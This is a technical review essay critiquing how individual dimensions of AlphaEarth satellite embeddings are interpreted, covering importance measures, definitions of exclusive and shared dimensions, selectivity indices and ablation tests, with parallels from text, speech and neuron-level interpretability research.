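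Recent remedies keep the shuffled data realistic. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) predicts an input from all the others, then shuffles only the prediction error, after a transformation that keeps the new values within the observed range. On house-price data, this cut one input's importance score in a linear model with interactions from about 220 to 0.72. The paper also found a similar problem in SHAP, a popular method that divides each prediction among the inputs. To explain the price of a house worth 8.8 units, SHAP relied on imaginary cases, including one with a predicted price of −1000. Random forests were affected much less on the same data, which is somewhat reassuring for tree-based land cover probes.

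These remedies change what the score measures. Borgonovo and colleagues describe their score as an input's unique contribution, or what it adds to all the others. In the ten-input test model, the true unique contribution of each correlated input falls from 0.1667 to 0.0332 when their correlation rises from 0 to 0.9, even though their weights stay the same. The two near-identical dimensions in the water example would both have unique contributions close to zero. The remedy removes false importance caused by impossible inputs, but anyone who reads the corrected score as a measure of the information a dimension carries will dismiss both dimensions. The mathematical guarantee also assumes that the dependence between inputs takes a particular form, called a Gaussian copula. AlphaEarth embeddings violate this assumption because they have a fixed length.

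### Three measures on the same 64 dimensions

*Physically Interpretable AlphaEarth Foundation Model Embeddings Enable LLM-Based Land Surface Intelligence* (Rahman, 2026), the preprint that introduced the dimension dictionary, provides the most direct evidence on how much the choice of measure matters for AlphaEarth. It compares the 64 dimensions with 26 environmental variables, using 12.1 million samples from the contiguous United States from 2017 to 2023. These variables are mostly continuous quantities, such as rainfall, temperature and elevation, rather than land cover classes, so the results test the measures more directly than they test any class-based role of a dimension.

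Rahman applied three measures. The first, Spearman correlation, compares the ranking of samples on one dimension with their ranking on one variable, and shows whether the relationship is positive or negative. The second, permutation importance, came from random forests that predicted each variable from all 64 dimensions. The third used the gradients of a Transformer, a type of neural network, that predicted all 26 variables together.

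The table lists the six dimensions whose strongest correlation has an absolute value of about 0.7 or more, using Google's numbering. The last column gives each dimension's role in the land cover study, assuming the study's labels are one higher than Google's.

| Dimension | Strongest correlation | Land cover classes in the other study |
|---|---|---|
| A57 | Annual precipitation, +0.78 | None |
| A40 | Daytime surface temperature, +0.78; soil organic carbon, −0.78 | Grassland |
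| A26 | Tree cover, −0.74 | Mangroves |
| A00 | Evapotranspiration (water vapour from soil and plants), −0.74 | None |
| A48 | Vegetation greenness (the EVI index), +0.73 | None |
| A50 | Mean air temperature, −0.70 | Cropland, shrubland, tree cover |

Half of these dimensions have no role in the land cover study, including A57, which was the most important predictor of both greenness indices in Rahman's random forests. The results don't contradict each other, because the studies differ in region, target and measure, but they are another reason not to dismiss the dimensions without a role. Overlap between dimensions could partly explain the difference, since A57 and A48 both correlate strongly with leaf area (+0.76 and +0.72) and may be partly interchangeable.

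A dimension's label can mislead if it omits the sign of the relationship. Low values of A26 go with tree cover, so a user who sees the label "tree cover" and looks for high values would find places with few trees. A26 also seems to be the dimension that Element 84 noticed at airports. Mangroves are trees and airfields have few, so one tree-related gradient might explain both the airport observation and A26's MDI score for mangroves, but that score doesn't show whether mangroves have high or low values.

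The three measures gave different results for most dimensions. Rahman used each measure to assign every dimension a main variable. Correlation and the random forest gave the same variable for 11 of the 64 dimensions (17%), and no dimension had the same main variable under all three measures. Across all 1,664 pairs of dimension and variable, the size of the correlation and the permutation importance had a correlation of only 0.45.

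Comparing only first choices is a strict test because several of the variables are closely related. If one measure links a dimension to one greenness index and the other links it to a different greenness index, that counts as a disagreement. Eleven matches are also more than the two or three expected if both measures' choices among the 26 variables were random. However, closely related variables don't explain all of the disagreement. Correlation assigned 26 dimensions to temperature, while the random forest's assignments were more spread out, with 14 dimensions for urban variables and 12 each for hydrology and terrain. Overlap between dimensions probably contributes too, because a correlation is calculated for one dimension alone, whereas a forest can leave out a temperature-related dimension if others already provide the same information.

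Agreement is higher for the strongest relationships. Correlation and the random forest both link A57 to precipitation, A40 to daytime surface temperature, A26 to tree cover, A48 to greenness and A50 to air temperature. According to the abstract, the strongest relationships converge across all three methods, which is hard to reconcile with the count of zero three-way matches.

Rahman also tested whether the results hold across space and time. For the spatial test, the models predicted the variables in 2° by 2° blocks held out of training. The Transformer's R², the share of variance it explains, was on average only 0.017 lower than with a random split. The largest drop was 0.083, for runoff. This is good evidence that the whole embedding carries environmental information that transfers between regions of the United States. However, the models used all 64 dimensions at once, so the test provides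 little information about single dimensions.

In the yearly test, Rahman calculated each dimension's correlations with the 26 variables separately for every year and compared these profiles between years. Profiles from different years had an average correlation of 0.963, and the figure for A57 was 0.997. The least stable dimensions were A63 (0.77) and A06 (0.78). Under the same assumption about numbering, A63 is the dimension that the land cover study found to be specialized for water. The test used only Spearman correlations, so it shows that this measure is stable from year to year but doesn't show whether different measures agree.

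Rahman writes that the disagreement "is expected given that each method captures different aspects". This is right, because measures can give different results even when all are calculated correctly, as the example with two near-identical dimensions shows. But then "A57 follows precipitation" is shorthand for a result under particular measures, and the data alone cannot justify a single name for a dimension whose main variable changes with the measure.

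When correlation and the random forest disagree on a dimension's main variable, the dimension dictionary uses correlation. It interprets the 34 dimensions that have at least one correlation above 0.5 in absolute value. Since the two methods agree on only 11 dimensions, at least 23 of those 34 would have a different main variable if the dictionary used the random forest instead. Rahman's evaluation of the finished system cannot show which method is better. Language models rated the system's answers 3.57 out of 5 for scientific accuracy, but their instructions defined accuracy partly as consistency with the relationships from the same analysis.

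## What exclusive and shared importance mean

A contribution score, however one calculates it, measures how much one dimension contributes to one class. Calling a dimension exclusive or shared requires comparing its scores across classes, and how one compares them can matter as much as the scores.

### Exact definitions

Let a(c, d) be the association score of dimension d for class c, and let k(c) be the number of dimensions that class c needs to reach 98% of full performance. Then:

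S(c) = the k(c) dimensions with the highest a(c, d)

n(d) = the number of classes c for which S(c) contains d

S(c) is the minimum subset of dimensions for class c, and n(d) is the number of classes whose minimum subset contains dimension d. A dimension is exclusive if n(d) = 1 and shared if n(d) is 2 or more. If n(d) = 0, it has no role.

"A64 is exclusive to water" therefore combines eleven conditions, one for each list, and only one of them concerns A64's rank for water.

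Researchers who study language models sort neurons, the models' internal units, in a similar way, but they don't agree on what "exclusive" means. Wang, Haddow and colleagues (2024), in *Sharing Matters*, gave models the same text in ten languages and called a neuron specific if it was active for only one language. *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language* (2025) describes a language's exclusive neurons as those that matter for it but aren't shared by all languages. By that looser standard, all 43 AlphaEarth dimensions with a role would be exclusive, because none is in all eleven minimum subsets.

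### Reading the association scores

Benavides-Martínez and colleagues print an excerpt of their association matrix with five of its 64 columns. The table below shows rounded scores and adds the size of each minimum subset. Bold marks the scores that put the dimension in that subset.

| Class | Places | A01 | A02 | A03 | A04 | A64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 2 | 0.038 | 0.098 | 0.066 | 0.018 | **0.139** |
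| Mangroves | 4 | 0.045 | 0.010 | 0.011 | 0.016 | 0.009 |
| Built-up | 5 | 0.004 | 0.109 | 0.048 | 0.006 | 0.004 |
| Snow/ice | 5 | 0.004 | 0.004 | **0.158** | 0.078 | 0.006 |
| Tree cover | 6 | 0.031 | 0.021 | 0.045 | 0.025 | 0.032 |
| Herbaceous wetland | 7 | 0.018 | 0.045 | 0.027 | **0.109** | 0.020 |
| Cropland | 8 | 0.016 | 0.027 | **0.056** | 0.037 | 0.018 |
| Bare/sparse vegetation | 10 | 0.027 | 0.022 | 0.035 | 0.017 | 0.041 |
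| Grassland | 10 | 0.021 | 0.032 | **0.055** | 0.027 | 0.016 |
| Moss/lichen | 12 | 0.009 | 0.027 | 0.034 | 0.014 | 0.029 |
| Shrubland | 12 | 0.014 | 0.028 | **0.089** | 0.018 | 0.019 |

Each run has two top places, so the scores for a class add up to 2 across all 64 dimensions. If all dimensions reached the top two equally often, each would score 2/64, or 0.031. The study reports about 10,000 runs per class. If the runs are independent, a score near 0.1 has a standard error of about 0.003, so the larger differences in the table are not sampling noise.

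A64's score of 0.139 for water is more than four times the uniform level, but it also means that A64 reached the top two in only 14% of the water experiments. "Specialist" therefore means only that a dimension reaches the top two more often than most others do. A64 and A62 together form water's minimum subset, yet they were the top pair in at most 14% of the water experiments. Several nearly interchangeable dimensions may alternate in the top two, or different dimensions may matter in different regions. The scores can't distinguish between these explanations.

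A02 scores 0.109 for built-up land and 0.098 for water, both more than three times the uniform level. It still has no role, because other dimensions fill the five places on the built-up list and the two on the water list. A03 counts as associated with cropland, where it scores 0.056, but not with water, where it scores 0.066. A dimension needs a score of at least 0.109 to get onto the built-up list, but 0.055 is enough for the grassland list.

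Lists of different lengths make sense as an answer to the question of how many dimensions each class needs. Exclusivity is a comparison between classes, though, and it is hard to interpret if the standard for one class is twice as high as for another. We can see how much this matters by applying the same minimum score to every class:

| Dimension | Classes in the study | Classes at 0.055 or more | Classes at 0.10 or more |
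|---|---|---|---|
| A01 | None | None | None |
| A02 | None | Built-up, water | Built-up |
| A03 | Cropland, grassland, shrubland, snow/ice | The same four and water | Snow/ice |
| A04 | Herbaceous wetland | Herbaceous wetland, snow/ice | Herbaceous wetland |
| A64 | Water | Water | Water |

At the lower threshold, A64 is the only specialist among the five dimensions. At the higher threshold, four of them are specialists, including A03, which the study puts in its broadest category. Only A64 and A01 keep the same classes at both thresholds. A64's water label therefore depends less on the threshold than A04's wetland label does, although the study gives both dimensions the same status.

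Counting classes above a threshold can work well. Geneticists do the same when they count the tissues in which a gene is active. In *A benchmark of gene expression tissue-specificity metrics*, Kryuchkova-Mostacci and Robinson-Rechavi (2016) compared nine measures of how specific a gene is to one tissue. They found that the simple count, which has the same form as n(d), gives "surprisingly good results" with a well-chosen threshold and was robust when they varied the threshold tenfold. For their RNA-sequencing data, however, they applied the same threshold to every tissue.

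Benavides-Martínez and colleagues justify the 98% cut by arguing that the remaining 2% of performance lies within the uncertainty of the WorldCover labels. But about a quarter of those labels are wrong, so the same argument would permit a cut at 95% or even 90%. Either cut would shorten the lists, and some exclusive dimensions could lose their role altogether.

### Do the most widely shared dimensions contribute little?

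The snow/ice list includes all three high-generalists, which is evidence against the claim that such dimensions contribute little to any one class. A03's scores strengthen that evidence. Its score of 0.158 for snow/ice is the highest of the 55 printed scores, above the water specialist's score for water and nearly twice A03's second-highest score, 0.089 for shrubland. A03 ranked in the top two for snow/ice about five times as often as it would under a uniform ranking.

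The excerpt omits A45 and A61, the other two high-generalists. Both must score at least 0.078, two and a half times the uniform level, because A04 scores that much for snow/ice and is not a high-generalist.

Evidence from language models also suggests that widely shared units can be important. Wang and colleagues found that the neurons active in all ten languages contributed most to the models' outputs, and that disabling them cut performance on downstream tasks by up to 91.6%. Part of that loss may reflect how many neurons they disabled at once. Even so, a dimension does not necessarily matter less because more classes use it.

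### Merging and splitting classes

WorldCover treats shrubland and tree cover as separate classes. Suppose its makers had combined them into one class called woody vegetation, and the new class's minimum subset contained every dimension from the two old subsets. A34 is only in the shrubland and tree cover subsets, so n(A34) would fall from 2 to 1. A34 would change from a generalist to a specialist, although the AlphaEarth model and its embeddings would be the same.

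Splitting a class has the opposite effect. If tree cover were split into closed forest and open forest, and both kept the old subset, A16 and A23 would no longer be exclusive. As long as the subsets otherwise stay fixed, merging classes never raises n(d) and splitting them never lowers it.

Mapmakers really do divide land in these different ways. To compare WorldCover with two other global maps, Xu, Tsendbazar and colleagues (2024), in *Comparative validation of recent 10 m-resolution global land cover maps*, reduced its eleven classes to seven. They pooled shrubland, grassland, moss/lichen, herbaceous wetland and mangroves as "mixed vegetation", partly because the map from the software company ESRI does not separate grassland from shrubland. Their reference data, on the other hand, do distinguish closed forest from open forest. The table applies each of these changes to the published lists:

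| Category | Original 11 classes | Shrubland and trees merged | Xu's 7 classes | Trees split in two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 20 | 21 | 23 | 18 |
| Low-generalist | 11 | 12 | 13 | 11 |
| Mid-generalist | 9 | 7 | 6 | 9 |
| High-generalist | 3 | 3 | 1 | 5 |

With Xu's seven classes, ten of the 43 dimensions change category. A40, which the study interprets as open vegetation shared by grassland and shrubland, becomes a specialist for mixed vegetation. A34 stays shared this time because trees remain a separate class. Fifteen of the 23 specialists belong to mixed vegetation, a broad class.

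In practice, researchers would rerun the experiments after changing the classes, and the subsets would change. If shrubs and trees were merged into woody vegetation, a probe for the new class would not have to separate them, so dimensions useful only for that distinction could drop out. Splitting forest into several classes could give a role to a dimension that currently has none. With only two classes, water and land, the two one-against-rest tasks are the same task with the labels swapped. If accuracy is the measure, both classes get the same minimum subset and no dimension can be exclusive to either.

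When Wang and colleagues repeated their analysis with three, five, seven and nine languages as the classes, the proportion of neurons shared by some but not all languages rose noticeably as they added languages. A neuron's type also depended on the input. In a task that tested factual knowledge, almost no neuron kept the same type across all examples.

Neuroscientists face the same difficulty with "concept cells", neurons in the human brain that respond to very few people or things. According to *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* (Rey, Ison and colleagues, 2014), the best-known one fired for seven different pictures of Jennifer Aniston but not for 80 pictures of other celebrities, landmarks and animals. Rey and colleagues point out that a patient typically sees only about 100 pictures in a session, so a neuron that responded to a single concept might have responded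 to others if the patient had seen more. They cite an estimate that each such neuron helps to encode 50 to 150 people or objects, which they regard as an upper bound.

In *NeurEO*, van der Plas, Bakermans and Athanasiadis (2026) compared AlphaEarth's dimensions with elevation and the nine land cover classes of the Dynamic World map at 100 places in the United Kingdom. For each dimension, they took the land cover in a small window around each pixel, weighted it by the pixel's value on that dimension, and averaged the windows. The average shows what tends to surround high values of the dimension, and in which direction. Dimension 47 had high values at water bodies and at the northern edges of woods, and negative values at the southern edges. Depending on whether one counts from zero or one, this is A48 or A47 in the land cover study, and neither has a role there. No common land cover map, including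 WorldCover, has a class for the northern edge of a wood, so a class-based method would probably miss this pattern. The sample is small and comes from one country, as van der Plas and colleagues acknowledge.

### Graded measures of selectivity

A graded measure avoids the cut by giving each dimension a number for how unevenly its scores are spread over the classes. The simplest is the ratio of the highest score to the second-highest. Kryuchkova-Mostacci and Robinson-Rechavi preferred an index called tau, which uses all the scores:

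τ = Σ (1 − x/x_max) / (N − 1)

Here x is the score for a class, x_max is the highest score, N is the number of classes, and the sum runs over all of them. Tau is 0 if all the scores are equal and 1 if only one class has a score above zero.

Vision researchers often use a selectivity index from neuroscience. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, applied it to the average activity of a network's units for each class:

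Selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the highest class average and μ_rest is the mean over the other classes. It looks different from tau, but if both use the same numbers, they always rank dimensions in the same order. With r = μ_rest/μ_max, tau equals 1 − r and the selectivity index equals (1 − r)/(1 + r).

Entropy is a third option, which *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) uses to find neurons associated with particular languages. One divides each score by the dimension's total, so that the shares p add up to 1, and calculates

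H = −Σ p log₂ p

For eleven classes, H ranges from 0 bits, if one class has the whole total, to 3.46 bits if all classes have equal shares.

Applied to the association scores, the measures give these results:

| Dimension | Label in the study | First-to-second ratio | Tau | Selectivity index | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A64 | Specialist | 3.4 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 2.77 |
| A04 | Specialist | 1.4 | 0.77 | 0.62 | 2.98 |
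| A02 | None | 1.1 | 0.71 | 0.55 | 3.01 |
| A03 | High-generalist | 1.8 | 0.71 | 0.54 | 3.19 |

A64 stands out on every measure. A03 is more selective than A04 by the ratio but less selective by the other three measures, which also include A03's moderate scores for many classes. The gap between the specialist A04 and the high-generalist A03 is small on all of them, and on tau and the selectivity index it is smaller than the gap between the two specialists.

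None of the four dimensions would count as specific by a threshold used in genetics. *An integrative atlas of chicken long non-coding genes and their annotations*, a survey of gene activity across chicken tissues, calls a gene tissue-specific if its tau is at least 0.95, which it equates with a first-to-second ratio of 4. The comparison is rough because a gene can have zero activity in a tissue, while all 55 printed association scores are above zero.

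A better yardstick is the value that a measure would take without any structure. *Towards Interpretable Deep Networks for Monocular Depth Estimation* (2021), a study of networks that judge distance from a single image, calculates the expected selectivity of a unit that responds at random and uses it as a baseline. We can do something similar here by dividing a dimension's total score among the eleven classes at random, with every possible division equally likely. The chance that the largest share exceeds s is then

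11(1 − s)¹⁰ − 55(1 − 2s)¹⁰ + 165(1 − 3s)¹⁰ − …

where the sum stops before the first bracket that is zero or negative. Tau depends only on the largest share, so this is also the chance of a higher tau. It comes to 55% for A03, 31% for A04 and 5% for A64. A04's profile is therefore no more lopsided than we would often see in a random division. Even A64's would turn up about three times among 64 dimensions. This doesn't make the scores themselves random, since thousands of experiments support each one, and other baselines are possible. It does show that a tau of 0.77 is weak evidence of specialisation. Whether there are more exclusive dimensions than chance would produce is a separate question about the lists as a whole.

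Labeling dimensions from a graded measure still requires a cutoff. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) describes a common procedure that selects the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy. This rule always labels some neurons "specific", even if selectivity is weak overall, and it can include neurons that several languages share. A gap in the scores would provide a less arbitrary cutoff. Kryuchkova-Mostacci and Robinson-Rechavi found such a gap for genes, most of which were either specific or active nearly everywhere, but *An information content principle explains regulatory patterns of gene expression* reports a substantial group in between. The full association matrix would make it easy to check whether the 64 AlphaEarth dimensions fall into separate groups or form a continuum.

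Graded measures also depend on the class list. If we leave out snow/ice and keep the other scores unchanged, A04's first-to-second ratio rises from 1.4 to 3.0, while A03's falls from 1.8 to 1.4. Kryuchkova-Mostacci and Robinson-Rechavi found that scores from only five tissues matched those from all 27 much better if the five included the testis, which has the most specific genes. They also warn that including many closely related tissues, such as several parts of the brain, biases the results. Grassland, shrubland and bare ground could have a similar effect in WorldCover.

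A unit can also have a high selectivity score for a class without detecting that class reliably. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, examined a unit in the image classifier AlexNet that scored 0.92 on the selectivity index for Monarch butterflies. Of the 60 images that activated it most, 59 showed Monarchs, which made it a Monarch detector by an earlier study's criterion. But those 59 were only 5% of the 1,241 Monarch images, and 72 others did not activate the unit at all. At a lower activation threshold that included more of the Monarchs, over 99% of the images above the threshold showed something else. Gale and colleagues conclude that the unit responds to an unknown feature that is more common in Monarchs than in other classes.

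Selective units also do not necessarily matter more to the network. Morcos and colleagues switched off units one at a time and measured how much performance dropped. In a small network that recognised handwritten digits, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the drop was only 0.095, and in a network that classified small photographs it was −0.428.

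## Sufficient, necessary and used dimensions

Removing dimensions and measuring the effect can test whether a set of dimensions is sufficient, necessary or used. A set is sufficient for a class if a probe trained on it alone does nearly as well as one trained on all dimensions. It is necessary if a probe trained without it does clearly worse. It is used by a particular system that reads the embedding if changing the set's values changes that system's output.

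### A code that stores one fact three times

Let P(S) be the performance of a new probe trained only on the dimensions in S, and let D be the full set. With the land cover study's tolerance of 2%:

S is sufficient if P(S) ≥ 0.98 · P(D)

S is necessary if P(D without S) < 0.98 · P(D)

By these definitions, a set is necessary exactly when the dimensions outside it are not sufficient. Both properties concern newly trained probes, but use requires a specific reader whose parameters stay fixed while the values in S change.

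Suppose a model records whether a patch is water in each of three dimensions, so that water becomes (1, 1, 1) and land becomes (0, 0, 0). This is called a repetition code. Suppose also that the model's output stage uses only dimension 3.

| Set | Sufficient? | Necessary? | Used by the output stage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimension 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Dimension 3 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Dimensions 1 and 2 | Yes | No | No |
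| All three | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Dimension 1 is sufficient, but a new probe can do without it and the output stage doesn't use it, so sufficiency implies neither necessity nor use. Dimension 3 shows that use doesn't imply necessity either. Scrambling it makes the output stage fail, but a new probe would work perfectly on dimensions 1 and 2. Necessity doesn't imply sufficiency, because a probe for the class of inputs whose two dimensions have the same sign needs both dimensions, and neither is sufficient alone.

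### What the ablation of water tested

The main result of Benavides-Martínez and colleagues is that 2 to 12 of the 64 AlphaEarth dimensions are sufficient to recover 98% of full performance. Their experiments did not test the particular dimensions they name, though the result is easily mistaken for one about those dimensions.

Each run used its own MDI ranking, so the 98% for water is an average over many different pairs. Judging by a supplementary figure, A64 and A62 are only the two dimensions that appear most often in those pairs. As the paper describes the procedure, the researchers never tested A64 and A62 as a fixed pair in every region.

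The published scores suggest that the named pair was rarely involved. Each run's two-dimension probe uses that run's two top-ranked dimensions, and A64 was one of them in only 14% of the water runs. The study doesn't report A62's score, but if it is no higher than A64's, at least 72% of the runs used neither dimension in this probe. Assuming that pairs did not on average outperform the full set, those runs must have averaged about 97% of full performance or more for the overall average to reach 98%.

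In most regions, then, some other pair did almost as well. This is good evidence that A64 and A62 are not necessary for recognising water within a region. It doesn't show whether they are sufficient, because they may separate water poorly in the regions where other dimensions did best.

Someone who wants to store only two of the 64 dimensions needs a fixed pair that works everywhere. The experiments support a weaker claim, that a user with labelled pixels from one region can usually find two dimensions that nearly suffice there. The user still has to download all 64 dimensions to find that pair.

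Four tests would separate these possibilities for water:

| Train a new probe on | What it would show | Reported? |
|---|---|---|
| The region's own top two dimensions | Whether some pair suffices locally | Yes |
| A64 and A62 in every region | Whether the named pair is sufficient | No |
| The other 62 dimensions | Whether the named pair is necessary | No |
| Two dimensions drawn at random | Whether the choice of pair matters | No |

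The missing tests would add only about a tenth to the work, since they need three more probes per run and each run already trains 31, one on all the dimensions and 30 on subsets of increasing size. The researchers could choose the pair using half of the regions and test it on the other half, to avoid using the same data for both.

### Why random subsets are the right baseline

A subset of dimensions that reaches 98% of full performance is impressive only if an arbitrary subset of the same size would do much worse. Guessing alone accounts for part of the 98%. Benavides-Martínez and colleagues balanced the target class against the others when they sampled pixels. If half the pixels came from the target class, guessing is right 50% of the time, so where the full probe is 95% accurate, a probe with no dimensions already reaches 53% of full performance.

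The closest evidence on how well arbitrary subsets of dimensions work comes from text embeddings. In *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025) shortened embeddings by keeping only the first few dimensions. On five text classification tasks, the model gte-Qwen2 scored only slightly lower with 8 of its 3,584 dimensions than with all of them. With 2 dimensions it scored 76.34, slightly higher than the 75.69 that an older model, E5-large, scored with all 1,024 of its dimensions. Some models learn to put the most useful information first, so Tsukagoshi and Sasano also tested randomly chosen dimensions, and found no difference that would affect their results.

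If eight arbitrary dimensions can nearly suffice, we learn little about a particular eight by finding that they suffice. But gte-Qwen2, unlike AlphaEarth, receives a written instruction describing the task before it computes the embedding, so it can devote much of the embedding to the property in question. E5-large, which gets no such instruction, lost performance steadily as its embeddings became shorter. The task also matters, because all the models declined steadily on retrieval. Retrieval means finding the documents that match a query, which requires finer distinctions than sorting texts into a few classes.

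Takeshita, Takeshita and colleagues (2025), in *Randomly Removing 50% of Dimensions in Text Embeddings has Minimal Impact*, ran a broader test with six models on 14 retrieval and 12 classification datasets. They deleted a random half of the dimensions and repeated the draw ten times. On average, the models kept between 95.4% and 98.2% of their classification performance, with little difference between draws. For retrieval, they kept between 87.3% and 99.6%. The lowest figure, for Contriever, is a loss of 12.7%, which is more than the "less than 10%" given in the abstract.

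They also removed dimensions one at a time and found that many removals improved the score, including 430 of the 1,024 in E5-large on the classification tasks. They call these dimensions "degrading" and suggest that removing dimensions at random lowers scores only slightly because it discards harmful dimensions along with helpful ones. However, the scores with one dimension missing lie between about 0.7140 and 0.7146, so many of these apparent gains and losses may be due to chance. Removing only the degrading dimensions raised one model's retrieval scores above the original, but they had identified those dimensions on the same benchmark, so a test on new datasets would be more convincing.

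Halving an embedding is also a mild cut compared with the AlphaEarth subsets, which discard between 81% and 97% of the dimensions. In text models, this is the range in which the choice of dimensions starts to matter. Takeshita, Takeshita and colleagues (2026), in *To MRL or not to MRL*, compared ordinary models with models that had undergone Matryoshka representation learning, a training method that rewards a model for making the first dimensions useful on their own. They trained five pairs of models that differed only in this respect. The ordinary models did as well or better until about 80% of the dimensions were gone, after which the Matryoshka models pulled ahead. (The paper calls its method "random truncation", but the researchers always removed the last dimensions.)

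*Peeling the Matryoshka* (2026) compares different subsets of dimensions of the same size, a control that the AlphaEarth study lacks. For three Matryoshka models, it compares the first dimensions with shuffled dimensions and with the last ones. It measures how often a text's nearest neighbours belong to the same category as the text, using categories from Wikipedia and from a collection of scientific papers. The first dimensions did better than both controls, by the widest margin when the subset was small. So a good subset can clearly outperform an arbitrary one of the same size, at least when training has ordered the dimensions. Whether A64 and A62 have a similar advantage over random pairs would need to be tested, and nothing in AlphaEarth's published design puts some dimensions ahead of others.

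### Spread over all 64 dimensions, yet cheap to cut

*From Foundation Embeddings to Cropland Maps* seems at first to contradict the claim that a few AlphaEarth dimensions are enough. Mughees, Montefoschi and colleagues (2026) separated cultivated from other land in the US state of Maine, using labels from the government's crop map. For each dimension, they calculated Cohen's d, the distance between the two class averages in standard deviations.

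| Size of the difference | Number of dimensions |
|---|---|
| Large (0.8 or more) | 31 |
| Medium | 10 |
| Small | 13 |
| Negligible | 10 |

The class means differed by an average of 0.80 standard deviations per dimension, and by about 2.0 on the strongest dimension. If both classes had bell-shaped distributions of equal width, the best threshold on an average dimension would classify 66% of a balanced sample correctly, and a threshold on the strongest dimension 84%. A logistic regression on all 64 dimensions classified 92.3% correctly. No single dimension separates the classes nearly as well as the whole embedding, and nearly half of the dimensions differ strongly between the classes.

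The same figures can be used to estimate roughly how well a random subset might do. The cropland list in the land cover study has eight dimensions. If eight random dimensions each had a difference of 0.8 and were independent within each class, their combined difference would be 0.8 × √8, or about 2.3, which corresponds to an accuracy of 87%. That is 94% of the accuracy with all 64 dimensions. Real dimensions overlap, so the true figure could be lower, but a carefully chosen subset, at 98%, may be only a few points better than a random one.

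Mughees and colleagues also tested whether any dimensions were unnecessary. In statistical tests, three of the 64 had not clearly differed between the classes in both average and spread. Without these three, a random forest's accuracy fell from 92.96% to 92.89%, and a logistic regression's from 92.28% to 92.13%. They conclude that no subset "can be dropped for free".

That conclusion is too strong for the evidence. The random forest's loss amounts to about 21 of the 30,000 test pixels, and training the same forest with a different random seed might change as many. The test pixels also came from the same patches as the training data, so they are not independent of it. The researchers tried only one way of choosing which dimensions to discard. Elsewhere in the paper, they advise treating differences of a few tenths of a point between classifiers as practically small, and this loss is smaller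 than that.

Their account of the apparent conflict is more persuasive. Benavides-Martínez and colleagues accept a 2% loss, while Mughees and colleagues ask for no loss. Both can be right if the information about a class is spread thinly and repeated across many dimensions, so that each removal lowers accuracy only slightly. A second result from Maine fits this explanation. Mughees and colleagues compressed the embeddings into principal components, which are weighted sums of all the dimensions that capture as much variation as possible without using the labels. The first two components gave an accuracy of 90.2%, which is 97.7% of the accuracy with all 64 dimensions and almost reaches the 98% cut-off for cultivated land.

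This makes it harder to treat a short list as a sign of specialisation. Maine is mostly forest, and farmland differs from the rest of the state along one of the main directions in which the whole landscape varies. A few numbers suffice because the task is easy there, and none of them needs to be specific to farmland. Using the principal components doesn't save storage, since calculating them requires all 64 dimensions.

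### From removing neurons to testing use

The distinction between information that a probe can find and information that a system uses comes largely from research on single units inside neural networks. In 2018, Morcos and colleagues found only a weak link between a unit's selectivity and its importance to overall performance. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, published the same year, Zhou, Sun and colleagues removed single units from large image classifiers. They also found a weak link for overall accuracy, but removing one unit could considerably reduce accuracy on particular classes, and selectivity helped predict how much a unit mattered to a given class. Averaging over all classes had concealed these effects. Their result supports the decision to test land cover classes one at a time.

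In *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2019), Dalvi and colleagues used probes to rank neurons by their relevance to linguistic properties, and checked the rankings by removing neurons and measuring the effect. In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (2022), Antverg and Belinkov raised two objections to the wider practice of ranking neurons with probes. Researchers often judged a ranking with the same probe that had produced it, which confuses the quality of the ranking with the quality of the probe. They also measured which neurons encoded a property rather than which ones the model used, and Antverg and Belinkov showed that these can differ.

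Both objections apply to the AlphaEarth experiments, which use the same tree-based algorithm to rank the dimensions for a region and then to score the subsets. Scoring the subsets with a logistic regression as well would be an easy way to check the first objection.

#### Dimension 414 in a speech model

More recently, Sivalingam and Thayasivam found a dimension in a speech model that looks dominant, but they did not test whether anything depends on it. In *Dimension 414 and Minimal Embedding Dimensions for Phonetic Feature Encoding in WavLM*, they studied WavLM, whose layers each represent a moment of sound with 768 numbers. They trained 39 probes, one for each combination of 13 layers and three properties: whether the vocal cords vibrate, whether the sound is a fricative such as "s", and whether it is nasal. Dimension 414 ranked first in 38 of the probes and second in the other.

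They then kept only the top-ranked dimensions, masked the rest, and found that performance rose steeply before levelling off. This is evidence that small subsets can be sufficient. They don't report removing dimension 414 or comparing the top-ranked dimensions with random subsets, so the result doesn't establish that dimension 414 is necessary.

The importance measure may also favour such a dimension. Integrated Gradients multiplies how far a value lies from a baseline by the average gradient on the way there:

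IG(j) = (xⱼ − baselineⱼ) × average of ∂f/∂xⱼ between the baseline and x

Sivalingam and Thayasivam used zero as the baseline and averaged the scores over all test sounds. With this method, a dimension that is always about 10 and has a weight of 0.05 in a linear probe would have an average score of about 0.5, although it doesn't help to tell any two sounds apart. Another dimension, with a value of 1 for voiced sounds and −1 for the others and a weight of 2, would separate the classes perfectly, but its scores of 2 and −2 would average to zero if both kinds of sound were equally common.

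A large constant offset could therefore put the same dimension at the top for three quite different properties. Dimension 414 is probably not just an offset, because in some layers its average over an utterance correlates strongly (0.7 or more in absolute value) with acoustic measurements related to the resonances of the vocal tract. But these correlations don't show how much the probes depend on the dimension. Using the average embedding as the baseline and retraining the probes without dimension 414 would resolve most of the doubts.

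#### Information that a probe finds but the output barely follows

The most direct recent test of whether a model uses its dimensions comes from biology. In *Do single-cell foundation models need 512 dimensions for one number?*, Zhang, Yang and Li (2026) studied networks that learn from the gene activity of individual cells by predicting hidden measurements. They found that three numbers per cell and a constant for each gene approximate much of what such a network computes. The most important of the three reflects how many genes the measurement detected.

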